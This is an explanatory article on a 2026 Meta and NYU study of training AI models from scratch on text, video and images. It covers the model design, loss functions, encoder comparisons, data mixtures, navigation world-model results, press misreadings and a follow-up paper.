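# Meta and NYU's 2026 study of video training and physical understanding in AI

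## The study and the claim made for it

In March 2026, twenty-one researchers at Meta and New York University published a study of what an AI model learns when it trains on video and images as well as text. Most well-known AI systems grew out of language models, which learn by predicting text one piece at a time. For *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained new models on a mixture of text, uncaptioned video, captioned images, and video frames paired with a description of the movement between them. They tested the models on language, on pictures, and on predicting what a robot's camera would show after the robot moved. Adding uncaptioned video improved the camera predictions more than any other addition they tried, and some press reports took this to mean that AI learns from video how one action leads to another.

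*Beyond Language Modeling* is dated 3 March 2026. Shengbang Tong, David Fan and John Nguyen are joint first authors. Fan and Nguyen work at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, and Tong lists both FAIR and New York University. Four senior authors share credit for advising: Luke Zettlemoyer and Koustuv Sinha of FAIR, and Yann LeCun and Saining Xie, who are listed only under New York University. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues, lists the paper on its website, with the abstract and a summary for lay readers.

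LeCun founded FAIR and spent 12 years at Meta. He confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving, Fortune (2025) reported. According to The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up, but Meta points to unlabeled video*, he did his part of the work on the study before he left. One week after the date on the paper, his new company AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) announced that it had raised $1.03 billion to build AI that copes better with the physical world than chatbots do, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Xie is AMI's chief science officer, and Michael Rabbat, another of the study's authors, is its vice-president for world models, according to eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* (2026). At least three of the study's authors therefore have a commercial stake in the general idea that the paper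 defends, which is some reason to read its more sweeping claims with care, though not to doubt its measurements.

### Why train on video

Tong and colleagues give two motives for the study, one of them philosophical. They write that text is "a lossy compression of reality", meaning that it keeps the outline but loses detail. A recipe may include the step of pouring batter into the pan, for example, but not how fast the batter spreads. They compare language models to the prisoners in Plato's allegory of the cave, who know the world only from shadows on a wall. They argue that the models have learned to describe the shadows without access to the objects that cast them, and so miss the physics, geometry and causality of the physical world.

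The other motive is the supply of data. Good text is finite and "approaching exhaustion", the authors write, while uncaptioned video is abundant and mostly unused. For the claim about text, they cite a podcast interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) provides firmer support. It estimated the stock of usable public text written by humans at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is the unit a model processes. In text it is usually a word or part of one, and averages about 0.8 of an English word. The paper projected that, if the trends of 2024 continued, language models would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80 percent interval).

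The same group predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024, but pushed the date back after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can work as well as books and scientific papers, and that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 result that up to four passes over a text are nearly as good as fresh material, but that the gains from further passes shrink quickly. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repeated passes, so repetition does not add to it.

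Developers can also stretch the supply of text in other ways. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second training exercise in which the model predicts text from a copy with random gaps. In experiments with only a few hundred million tokens, this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. AI-generated text is another option, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found no definitive evidence that it can fully make up for a shortage of human text in the main stage of training.

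The shortage of text gives developers a reason to try video, because video is so plentiful. *AI in 2030*, a forecast by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that images, video and audio might enlarge the public stock of data tenfold or more. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on how many tokens one counts for a second of video. Villalobos and colleagues assumed about 30, whereas the models of Tong and colleagues take in one frame per second and represent it with 256 tokens. Epoch AI also attached the condition that training on such data must bring matching improvements in valuable abilities. Only experiments can show whether video will teach a model anything that text would have taught it.

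### Why the models started from nothing

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict general data before anyone adapts it to a task. A language model might learn to predict each next word in trillions of words of web pages before its makers teach it to hold a conversation. Most earlier projects that combined vision and language started with a pretrained language model and then taught it to handle images.

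That shortcut saves a great deal of computing, but it would have kept Tong and colleagues from isolating the effect of video. Suppose a language model, after further training on video, correctly predicts that a cup pushed off a table will fall. It may have learned that from the video or from any of the thousands of sentences about falling cups in its original training text, and there is no way to tell which from the final model. The researchers therefore started each model with no prior training, kept the computing budget and training settings fixed within each set of comparisons, and varied one factor at a time. If a model trained on text and video then does better at some task than a model trained on text alone, the difference comes from the video.

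The main network is trained from scratch, but it receives images and video frames through a visual encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. This encoder was already trained before the study began, and the researchers left it unchanged throughout. Their default encoder, SigLIP 2, had learned from images together with text. Even video without captions therefore reaches the main network in a form that language has helped shape, which matters for any claim about what models learn "from video alone".

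Training from scratch also keeps the models small. The default model uses 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) for each token, and the longest runs covered about a trillion tokens. According to Stanford HAI, leading commercial models train on tens of trillions. The study covers only pretraining, not the later stages in which developers refine a model with instructions and rewards.

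### What the researchers measured

Tong and colleagues tracked four abilities: predicting text, answering questions about images, generating images, and navigation.

For text they used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts; lower is better. For a text of n tokens it is

exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, given everything before it. A model with a perplexity of 13 is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 13 equally likely tokens. The authors computed perplexity on web text that they had held back from training and on an in-house collection called Notes, which differs more from the training text.

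Visual question answering (VQA) means answering written questions about images, such as how many chairs are in a kitchen photograph. The authors averaged accuracy over 16 existing tests, which include questions about charts, scanned documents and science diagrams. They first gave each model a short round of extra training on question-and-answer examples. The scores therefore show how good a starting point pretraining provided, but are weak evidence of what the models could do before the extra training.

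In image generation, the model instead turns a description, such as "two red apples to the left of a bowl", into a picture. Standard tests check whether the picture matches the description.

The navigation task uses the idea of a world model, which predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. Given a view of a corridor and the command "turn left", for example, a world model would produce a picture of the left-hand wall. In the study, the present state is four frames from a robot's camera, the action is a movement written as numbers in text, and the next state is the frame the camera records afterwards. The task and its data come from an earlier project, the Navigation World Model, which was built with the help of Amir Bar, Gaoyue Zhou and LeCun, who also co-wrote the new paper.

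### The claim and the headlines

Based on the navigation results, Tong and colleagues write in their abstract that joint training on text and vision "leads naturally to world modeling, with capabilities emerging from general training". In the introduction, they write more precisely that the ability to predict comes "primarily" from general material such as video, and less from recordings made for navigation. Their main evidence is that performance levelled off once navigation recordings made up about 1 percent of the training data. The paper's lay summary on ICML's website omits "primarily" and describes world modeling as something that "emerges from multimodal pretraining rather than domain specific data".

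In all of these versions, the claim is about where an ability comes from. Anyone who builds such systems could use it to decide whether to spend money on collecting more robot recordings or on general video. The claim does not cover how much the model understands about the physical world, so one could accept all of it and still think the ability is rather limited.

The Decoder kept close to the paper and reported that the ability comes mainly from general training. Its sub-heading, "World modeling shows up without explicit training", goes a little further than the evidence, since the models that did well had trained on at least some navigation recordings. ThePrint's *Meta, NYU study finds video, not text, is better at teaching AI* (2026) went much further. It attributes to the researchers the claim that systems trained on large amounts of video pick up "how objects move, how spaces connect,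 and how one action leads to another", though none of their experiments tests whether a model can tell what caused what. The article also misreads the 1 percent result when it says the model had absorbed "the remaining 99 percent" of its ability from watching ordinary video. The 1 percent is a share of the training data and doesn't show how much of the ability came from each source. The remainder was not all ordinary video either, since uncaptioned video supplied a quarter of that mixture, alongside text, captioned images and videos with written descriptions of actions. The headline's contrast between video and text is also misleading, because adding text improved the navigation predictions too, though by less.

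The paper mentions causality in its introduction, in a list of things that text fails to capture. The closest it comes to testing causality is a set of appendix illustrations, described as counterfactual, in which the model starts from the same four frames and generates different sequences of views for different commands. A command is an intervention, and a model that draws one view for "left" and another for "right" has learned what difference the command makes, so the press had some basis for linking the study to causality. But the cause is always the camera's own movement, and the effect is always a change in what the camera shows. The task barely tests whether the model has learned anything about one object acting on another.

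### Four things "physical understanding" can mean

The phrase "understands the physical world" causes much of the confusion because it covers at least four abilities. A system can have some of them without the others, and each needs its own kind of test. A robot facing a table with a cup near the edge can illustrate the differences.

Predicting a view means producing the picture the camera will record after a given move. If the robot rolls half a metre forward, the cup should look larger and sit further from the centre of the frame. A model can get this right by learning how scenes shift as a camera moves, without learning what happens when something pushes a cup. Most of what a robot passes in a typical recording stays where it is.

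To test whether a model can recognise an impossible event, a researcher shows it one video in which the cup slides off the table and falls, and another in which the cup slides off and hangs in the air. The model passes if its predictions fit the second video less well than the first, which is a measure of surprise. The test requires no command or drawing. A model that predicts camera views well could still fail if hardly anything fell in its training videos, and a model that passes may have no way to say what was wrong.

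To answer a causal question, a model must work out which event made the difference. For example, to judge whether a cup would have fallen if the robot had stopped a second earlier, it must compare what happened with something that did not happen. Language models can answer many such questions from text alone, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model learned anything from video unless the question depends on details that only the video contains.

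Acting successfully is harder to fake, because a robot that has to carry a cup to the sink must choose its movements and correct its mistakes, and small errors in prediction can add up over many steps. Tong and colleagues did test a form of planning. A search procedure proposed 120 sequences of movements, and the model predicted the views along each. The procedure then kept the five sequences whose final view looked most like a picture of the goal and averaged them into a plan. But the researchers never ran the plan on a robot. They scored it by its distance from the path a robot had taken in an old recording. A plan that would have hit the table could still score well if it stayed close to that path, while a sensible detour would score worse.

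## How the model learns from text, images and video

A language model predicts each next token from a fixed vocabulary of word pieces. Images have no such vocabulary, so a network that handles both needs something else to predict for images. Chameleon, an earlier Meta model, replaced each patch of an image with the nearest entry in a fixed list of patterns. This let it process images the same way as text, but the images lost detail. In *Transfusion*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) kept the patches as lists of continuous numbers and trained one network both to predict the next token in text and to recover images from noisy copies, a method called diffusion. In a controlled comparison at 7 billion parameters, their design needed about one thirty-fourth of Chameleon's computing to match its image quality, and 50 to 60 percent to match its performance on text. Tong and colleagues adopted this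 design with a few changes.

### From a video clip to a sequence of tokens

The researchers' software keeps one frame per second of video and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. The visual encoder, SigLIP 2, divides the frame into 16 rows of 16 patches, each 14 pixels square, and produces a list of numbers for each of the 256 patches. A linear layer converts each list to the length the main network uses, producing one visual token per patch. When the input is text, the tokenizer from Meta's Llama 3 splits it into word pieces, and the model looks up a learned list of numbers for each piece. The main network then receives a single sequence of equally long lists, some from text and some from images.

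Each frame takes up 258 tokens, including a marker token at each end. The model trains on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so each sequence has room for 15 complete frames, or 15 seconds of silent video. The same sequence could instead hold about 3,300 words of text.

The order of the pieces determines what the model practises. It practises drawing when a caption comes before its image, and describing when the caption comes after. In uncaptioned video, the model predicts each frame from those before it. Action-conditioned video has a written action between the earlier and later frames. For robot recordings, the action is a short string of numbers. Tong's doctoral defence slides, *Searching for Multimodal Intelligence*, give the example "dx=+4.96, dy=+1.50, dyaw=+0.51", which stands for a distance forward, a distance to the left and a turn. The model has no special component for such commands.

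A mechanism called attention lets each token draw on other tokens. A text token can draw only on earlier tokens, since otherwise the model could copy the next word instead of predicting it. Video frames follow the same rule, so a patch in the third frame can draw on the first two frames but not the fourth. Within a frame, each patch can draw on every other patch, because a picture has no natural reading order and a cup's handle may be on either side of the cup.

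Zhou and colleagues found that two-way attention, which lets patches of the same image use information from each other in both directions, greatly improved image quality in a model with 760 million parameters. It cut the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, from 61.3 to 20.3 (lower is better). The benefit almost vanished when they added a more elaborate image-processing component that already linked the patches in both directions. Tong and colleagues left that component out, so their model depends on two-way attention.

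### Two exercises and one score

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it. For text, the loss is

L_text = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is again the probability of the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the loss, while a probability of 0.25 adds 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token.

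For images and video frames, the researchers used flow matching, a form of diffusion training. The software takes the clean numbers z₀ that the encoder produced for a frame, draws random noise ε, and mixes the two:

z_t = (1 − t) · ε + t · z₀.

Here t is a random number between 0, which gives pure noise, and 1, which gives the clean frame. The model receives the mixture and has to predict the direction from the noise to the clean frame, which is z₀ − ε. The loss is the squared error:

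L_flow = average of ‖v − (z₀ − ε)‖²,

where v is the model's prediction.

For example, if the clean value is the single number 2, the noise is −1 and t is 0.25, the model receives 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 2 = −0.25 and should predict 2 − (−1) = 3. Moving the remaining three-quarters of the way at that rate gives −0.25 + 0.75 × 3 = 2, the clean value. If the model predicted 2.5 instead, its squared error would be (3 − 2.5)² = 0.25.

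The model cannot work out the correct direction from −0.25 alone, because a clean value of 0.5 and noise of −0.5 would have produced the same input, with a correct direction of 1. It has to use the rest of the sequence, such as the caption of a captioned image or the earlier frames of an uncaptioned video. The noisier the current video frame is, the more the model must rely on earlier ones, so learning to remove noise can teach it how scenes change.

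The total loss is a weighted sum:

L = 1 × L_text + 3 × L_flow.

For one text token with a probability of 0.25 and one visual value with a squared error of 0.25, the combined loss would be 1.39 + 3 × 0.25 = 2.14. The researchers chose the weights to keep joint training stable. Zhou and colleagues had used a weight of 5 for images after preliminary trials.

Each frame gets its own random t, which applies to all of its 256 tokens. The earlier frames that the model relies on during training are therefore noisy too, some slightly and some almost beyond recognition. Images that come before their captions are also noisy, and Zhou and colleagues found that this does some harm. When they capped the noise on these images at half the full range, a standard score for caption quality rose from 25.4 to 29.4, with little effect on anything else.

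### Writing text and generating a frame

The trained model writes text as any language model does. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. If the software picks the marker that opens an image, it then appends 256 lists of random numbers, and the model predicts a direction for all of them at once. The software moves the numbers a short way in that direction, and the model predicts a new direction from the result. After 25 such steps, the image is finished. The software adds the closing marker, and the model goes back to writing text.

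In the one-number example, a perfect model that started from noise of −1 would predict 3 at every step, and 25 equal steps of 0.12 would bring the number to 2. A real model's predictions change because each step gives it a slightly less noisy input. The model generates multiple frames of video one at a time, using each finished frame as context for the next, so a mistake in an early frame can carry over into later ones.

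For the image-generation tests, the researchers strengthened the effect of the written description with a common technique called classifier-free guidance. They had removed the surrounding context from a random 10 percent of training examples, so the model also learned to generate images without a prompt. At each step of generation, the software takes the difference between the predictions made with and without the description and multiplies it by three. The researchers used this setting for every model without tuning it.

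After the 25 steps, the output is still 256 lists of numbers in the encoder's format. A separately trained network, the decoder, turns them into pixels.

### Separate layers for words and pictures

Each layer of the network has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token on its own. In the original Transfusion design, text and visual tokens go through the same feed-forward networks. Tong and colleagues gave each layer two feed-forward networks, one for text and one for vision, and kept the attention shared.

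The default model has 2.3 billion parameters but uses only 1.5 billion for each token, because text tokens skip the vision feed-forward networks and visual tokens skip the text ones. Each set of feed-forward networks must therefore hold about 0.8 billion parameters, and the two kinds of token share the remaining 0.7 billion. Each token takes as much computation as it would in a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters.

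The change lowered perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13. It also raised the score on DPG-Bench, which checks how well generated pictures follow long, detailed descriptions, from 0.45 to 0.47 out of 1. The researchers take this as evidence that words and pictures compete for capacity in shared layers. But the new model also has 50% more parameters, and some of the gain may come from size alone. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) likewise identifies shared attention with separate feed-forward networks as an arrangement that helps text and vision reinforce each other. Tong and colleagues then tested mixture-of-experts models, which learn how to divide the work.

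### Why an encoder built for recognition also draws better

Most image generators use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to compress an image into a small set of numbers and rebuild it from them. Stable Diffusion's VAE, for example, reduces a 256-by-256-pixel colour image from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. It is trained to reproduce images accurately, whatever they show. Semantic encoders such as SigLIP 2 learn to recognise what is in an image, and developers long assumed that they discard too much detail to be useful for generating images. Several earlier systems therefore used two encoders, one for answering questions about images and one for generating them.

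Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, challenged that assumption. They left a semantic encoder unchanged and trained only a decoder to turn its output back into pixels, a combination they called a representation autoencoder. With a small version of SigLIP 2, the rebuilt images had an FID of 0.53, compared with 0.62 for Stable Diffusion's VAE. The encoders differed far more in how well a probe, a simple classifier trained on their output, could name the main object in an image. The probe was right 79.1 percent of the time with SigLIP 2 and about 8 percent with the VAE.

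Generating new images in the semantic format took more work because the format is so large. DINOv2, a semantic encoder that learned from images without captions, describes an image with 256 tokens, each a list of 768 numbers. The total is 196,608 numbers, exactly as many as the pixels contain. Standard diffusion training failed on this format, partly because the network was too narrow. A network's width is how many numbers it carries for each token. Noise pushes a token in every direction, and a network narrower than the token cannot carry enough information to remove all of it. Zheng and colleagues proved that when a network of width d, narrower than the token length n, learns to reproduce a single image, its average error cannot fall below (n − d)/n. For a width of 384 and a length of 768, this limit is 0.5, and they measured an error of 0.52.

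The amount of noise was also wrong. When many numbers describe the same image, a network can average out moderate noise and recover the picture too easily to learn much. Zheng and colleagues therefore replaced each noise share s with

s′ = αs / (1 + (α − 1)s), where α = √(m/n),

m is the number of values in the new format and n the number in the old one. In going from 4,096 values to 196,608, α is about 6.9, and a mixture that was half noise becomes 87 percent noise. According to Tong's slides, this correction alone brought the FID of generated images from 23.1 down to 4.8. Tong and colleagues likewise shifted their training towards the noisier end.

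The researchers then compared encoders within their own model. With separate feed-forward networks, replacing Stable Diffusion's VAE with SigLIP 2 raised the DPG-Bench score from 0.47 to 0.57 and lowered perplexity slightly, from 15.13 to 15.06. A model that used SigLIP 2 for understanding and the VAE for generating images did worse than SigLIP 2 alone on both measures.

Different encoders produce flow-matching losses of very different sizes, so a fixed weight of 3 puts more emphasis on vision with some encoders than with others, which could make the comparison unfair. The researchers checked this by adjusting the weights at every step to keep the two losses in balance.

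| Encoder | DPG-Bench, fixed weights | DPG-Bench, balanced weights | Perplexity, fixed weights | Perplexity, balanced weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 0.570 | 0.612 | 15.06 | 15.36 |
| VAE of FLUX.1 | 0.498 | 0.510 | 14.96 | 15.14 |
| VAE of Stable Diffusion | 0.470 | 0.480 | 15.13 | 15.35 |

SigLIP 2 stayed ahead on images and its lead grew, though text prediction became slightly worse. It most likely leads because the numbers it produces for images already separate cats from dogs and kitchens from corridors, so the model has less to learn to connect descriptions with pictures. Familiarity with captions cannot fully explain the lead, because DINOv2 and WebSSL, which learned from images alone, also beat the VAEs. Tong, Zheng and Xie, who worked on the study, had helped to develop representation autoencoders, so they were testing their own method. The balanced-weight check makes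 the result more convincing.

SigLIP 2 loses fine detail as its layers get better at identifying objects. Tong and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy at naming the main object rose from 12.8 percent at the first layer to 86.3 percent at the last. Over the same layers, the fidelity of images rebuilt from the encoder's output fell from 29.6 to 20.9 decibels, which means that the average squared error per pixel grew more than sevenfold. The main model uses the last layer. The decoder that rebuilt the images had trained on only 3 million images, and the researchers note that more and better-chosen data would reduce the loss of detail.

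A later method recovers some of the detail without retraining the encoder. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write that the original method still rebuilds images less well than specialised VAEs. They summed the outputs of the encoder's last several layers instead of using only the final one, which greatly improved the rebuilt images. Their full method, which includes other changes, also improved predictions of a robot's camera view.

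A model will have trouble predicting where an object goes next if its image encoder loses details such as which way the object faces. Tong's slides describe a search for pairs of images that CLIP, an older encoder trained on captions, encodes almost identically but DINOv2 distinguishes. The pairs included a rabbit facing left and a rabbit facing right, one drink and two drinks, and a pair of glasses on one side of a slipper and on the other. SigLIP 2 may lose fewer of these details because its training included locating objects and because the main network receives all 256 patches in order.

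### What the models trained on

The text came from DCLM, a large filtered collection of web pages. The uncaptioned video came from YouTube and from research collections, including Kinetics, which shows people doing various activities, and Something-Something, which shows people doing simple things with everyday objects, such as pushing something off a table. The research collections come with labels, but the researchers left these out when they used the clips as uncaptioned video. The image-text pairs came from MetaCLIP, a set of images and captions gathered from the web, and from an in-house set of Shutterstock photographs.

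The action-conditioned video came from two sources. The first was the navigation data, which pairs recordings from robots' cameras with the movement that led from one view to another. The second was about 12 million YouTube clips with written descriptions of what happens between one stretch of video and the next. An AI model wrote these descriptions, then checked whether each one described an action and whether the action matched the video.

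The researchers combined these sources in different proportions for different experiments. The main mixtures were as follows, as shares of all training tokens:

| Experiment | Total tokens | Text | Uncaptioned video | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text plus video | 1.04 trillion | 50% | 50% | none |
| Text plus captioned images | 1.04 trillion | 50% | none | 50% image-text pairs |
| Long mixture-of-experts run | 1 trillion | 50% | 25% | 22.5% image-text pairs, 2.5% action-conditioned video |
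| Navigation data plus video | 100 billion | none | 50% | 50% navigation data |
| Navigation data in varying amounts | 200 billion | 25% | 25% | 0.1–25% navigation data; the rest image-text pairs and clips with written actions |

Another run of 1.04 trillion tokens combined all the types of data, with text again making up half. Video made up at most half of these mixtures, and only a quarter of several. It exceeded half only in a small experiment on visual question answering, where it supplied 80 billion of 100 billion tokens.

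The amount of video was still large in absolute terms. The text-plus-video run used 520 billion video tokens. At 256 tokens a frame and one frame a second, that is about 2 billion seconds of video, or 64 years, if no clip appeared twice.

### How far "from scratch" and "uncaptioned" hold

The already trained encoder gave the main network a large head start. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues trained the encoder at Google DeepMind on 10 billion images and 12 billion accompanying texts in 109 languages (*SigLIP 2*, 2025). In the basic exercise, the encoder and a companion network for text received about 32,000 images and their texts at a time, and learned to judge whether each possible pairing of image and text belonged together. The encoder also learned through captioning, finding the part of an image that a phrase describes, and describing a marked region. In the last fifth of training,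 the researchers added exercises that use only images, such as filling in hidden patches.

The encoder trained on 40 billion examples in total, about 20 times the number of frames in the text-plus-video run. The main network therefore did not have to learn the difference between a cup and a bowl on its own, even when it trained on uncaptioned video.

This does not undermine the comparisons between types of data, because every model with the same encoder had the same head start. If adding video helps more than adding captioned images, the encoder cannot explain the difference. SigLIP 2 also learned from individual images, which did not directly teach it how one moment leads to the next, so the main network had to learn that from its own training data. The experiments cannot support the stronger claim that a system could learn as much from video without help from language. Repeating the navigation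 tests with DINOv2 or WebSSL would have tested this fairly directly, but the paper reports those tests only with the default encoder.

The training data also includes language in the form of AI-written descriptions of actions. A model trained on these descriptions picks up some of what another model had already learned about actions and their results. This doesn't happen with the text-plus-video mixture or in the navigation run that added only uncaptioned video.

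### What one frame a second leaves out

A cup that falls from a table 75 centimetres high reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds. At one frame per second, at most one frame can show it in the air, and about 60% of the time none will. The model typically gets a frame of the cup on the table, then one of it on the floor. It can learn that the second frame tends to follow the first, but it has almost no chance to learn that falling objects speed up. Collisions are even harder to capture, because two billiard balls touch for less than a thousandth of a second and both may have stopped by the next frame. Many clips in Something-Something last only a few seconds, so the model may get only three or four frames of an entire push and fall.

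The encoder processes each frame separately, so it cannot recover what happens between the sampled frames. The researchers could not simply have sampled more often, because at ten frames a second, a sequence of 4,096 tokens would cover only a second and a half, and training on the same video would take ten times as much compute. Tong and colleagues do not discuss the frame rate among their limitations.

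Slow sampling does less harm when a camera is moving through a mostly still scene. A robot at walking pace covers about a metre in a second, and much of the scene stays in view. The navigation data also has a finer time step, with predictions a quarter of a second apart. The training video was therefore much better suited to teaching how a view shifts as the camera moves than how objects fall, bounce or break.

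## Training-mixture experiments: does video help or hurt language and vision?

A model that also learns to handle images may get worse at language, because both tasks share a limited number of parameters. Researchers call this loss the "modality tax". If training on video made models much worse at language, the abundance of video would do little to relieve the shortage of text. Tong and colleagues measured the loss by keeping the amount of text constant and varying the data they added to it.

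### The main comparison

The researchers trained one model on 520 billion tokens of web text and three others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. The additional data was uncaptioned video for one model, image-text pairs from MetaCLIP for another, and a mix of both with action-conditioned video for the third. The researchers compared the models' perplexity on held-out DCLM text and on the less familiar Notes collection.

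| Training data | Rank on DCLM | Rank on Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2 | 1 |
| Text and uncaptioned video | 1 | 2 |
| Text and all the other data | 3 | 3 |
| Text and image-text pairs | 4 | 4 |

The gaps were small. On DCLM, the model also trained on video was level with the text-only model or slightly ahead. On Notes, all three mixtures did slightly worse than text alone. Notes is the better test of whether language skills carry over to unfamiliar writing, so adding video did slightly weaken generalization. Tong and colleagues acknowledge "a minor trade-off in text generalization" and predict that it will shrink with more training, but they have not shown this.

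The models trained on equal amounts of text, but each mixed model processed twice as many tokens as the text-only model and so took about twice as much computation to train. The comparison therefore shows that a developer who has run out of text can add video with little harm to language. It did not test whether a developer with a fixed computing budget should replace some text with video, which the scaling experiments address.

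The training mixture mattered more for visual tasks. Image-text pairs were essential for answering questions about images, and the model trained on all the data scored highest. The researchers did not test image generation in the model trained on text and uncaptioned video, because it had never been trained to generate images from descriptions.

### Are captions to blame?

Adding video to the training data did not worsen perplexity on DCLM, but adding image-text pairs did. Tong and colleagues attribute the difference to the captions, which are short descriptions that read little like ordinary web pages. A model trained on them may therefore get slightly worse at predicting web pages. Uncaptioned video has no words, so it cannot have this effect. The explanation is plausible because captions pass through the same feed-forward networks as other text, whereas video frames do not.

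To test the idea, the researchers measured how far three sets of captions were from DCLM. They took 100,000 texts from each source, cut the long ones to 2,000 characters, and used another AI model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then averaged the lists for each source and calculated the cosine distance between the averages:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

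where a is the average for a set of captions and b is the average for DCLM. The distance is 0 if the two averages point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge.

MetaCLIP's original web captions had a distance of 0.196, Shutterstock's captions had 0.215, and captions written by an AI model for MetaCLIP's images had 0.286. The high figure for the AI-written captions is unsurprising, since the researchers had told the model to pack information into one or two sentences and never to begin with "A", "An" or "The". Perplexity was worse with the Shutterstock and AI-written captions than with MetaCLIP's original captions, especially on Notes.

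A correlation across three sources cannot support the conclusion. If distance were unrelated to perplexity, three sources would still fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. With so few points, even a correlation coefficient of 0.99 would miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. A distance between averages also ignores variation within each source, so two collections could have the same average even if no text in one resembled any text in the other. Shutterstock also differs from MetaCLIP in its pictures, not only its captions.

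The comparison between MetaCLIP's original and AI-written captions is more informative because the pictures are the same, so the wording is the likely reason for the difference in perplexity. But it doesn't rule out that the pictures also do harm. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to train one model on the photographs alone and another on the captions alone. Uncaptioned video is an imperfect substitute for uncaptioned photographs because neighbouring frames look much alike, so the same number of tokens contains less variety.

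In their discussion, Tong and colleagues attribute the modality tax to captions and to networks that divide their capacity too rigidly, rather than to "the visual modality itself". In the lay summary on ICML's website, they claim only that differences between captions affect perplexity more than adding images does. The March experiments support this weaker claim better.

In the caption tests, AI-written captions improved answers to questions about images, while Shutterstock's data improved image generation. The researchers combined the strengths of different sources by using MetaCLIP data to train the model to describe images and Shutterstock data to train it to generate them.

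### Text helps images more than images help text

Tong and colleagues next varied the amounts of text and image data independently. They used 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 billion tokens each of DCLM text and Shutterstock images, which made 24 combinations, excluding the one with no data.

Adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently improved image generation. It lowered the flow-matching loss on held-out images and raised the score on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right colours and positions. Adding images to a fixed amount of text slightly improved perplexity on DCLM and slightly worsened it on Notes, much as adding video had in the main comparison.

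This result does not fit neatly with the caption explanation. Shutterstock's captions are further from web text than MetaCLIP's, yet adding Shutterstock data did not worsen perplexity on DCLM. The harm may take longer to appear, since these runs were at most a fifth as long as those in the main comparison.

Tong and colleagues suggest that text helps because image-generation tests start from written descriptions, and a model that is better at language follows descriptions better. That cannot be the whole explanation, because *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* later showed that adding text also improves a model's predictions of images that come with no description. The follow-up paper suggests that text and images reflect the same underlying structure of the world, so learning one prepares a model for the other.

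### Preparing a model to answer questions about images

Tong and colleagues compared training a model only on questions about images with training it on more varied data. They trained one model on 20 billion tokens of visual question answering and another on 100 billion. They trained three more on 20 billion tokens of visual question answering plus 80 billion tokens of either video, image-text pairs or ordinary text. All three did better than the model trained on 100 billion tokens of question answering, even though they were trained on only a fifth as much question-answering data.

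The test is stronger evidence for the value of varied training data than for the value of video in particular. Adding 80 billion tokens of text without images prepared a model for questions about images better than adding another 80 billion tokens of such questions did. The three additions may well have helped for different reasons. For instance, text can supply the facts and vocabulary needed to answer a question about a science diagram, while video gives a model practice with how scenes look.

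Repetition may also have hurt the model trained only on questions. Cambrian-7M, which the researchers used for extra training before their VQA tests, has about seven million examples. If the 100 billion tokens came from a collection of similar size, the model trained on each example many times, and some of the advantage of video, captions and text was that they were new. Video did outperform the alternatives in the navigation experiments, which have a similar design.

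The researchers repeated the VQA comparison at a larger scale. With a variety of visual encoders, a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text and 520 billion of mixed visual data outscored the text-only model after both had the same extra training on questions. But the text-only model had never received an image before that extra training, and the researchers first had to train the layer that connects it to the encoder. Its lower score mainly confirms that experience with images helps a model answer questions about them.

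### What the follow-up revised

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* appeared in August 2026. Its first author is Junlin Han, and four of its seven authors, including Tong and Fan, had worked on the March study, so it is not an independent check. However, it includes some of the controls that the March experiments lacked. It confirms that text helps vision far more than vision helps text, and it revises the claim that training on pictures does not hurt language performance.

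The most direct test used 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of visual data, mostly without captions. The researchers varied the kind of visual data and compared each model's perplexity with that of a model trained on the text alone.

| Visual data | Change in perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Plain single-colour images | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
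| Shutterstock photographs | +0.075 |

Most of this data had no captions, so caption wording probably doesn't explain the harm from video and photographs. The researchers' explanation is that realistic images are hard to predict and take up capacity the model could have used for language. The harm is small. In the March study, giving text and images separate feed-forward networks made more than ten times as much difference. The researchers used the same random seed for every run, so the results don't show how much such small differences vary by chance.

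The benefit from plain colours is stranger, because a blank red square contains nothing about language. The benefit disappeared in a control run where the network processed the visual data but received no training signal from it. Something about learning an easy second task therefore seems to make the network better at its main one. In the March result, video slightly improved perplexity on DCLM. Since plain colours can produce a larger improvement, that result is not evidence that the model learned anything about language from what the video showed.

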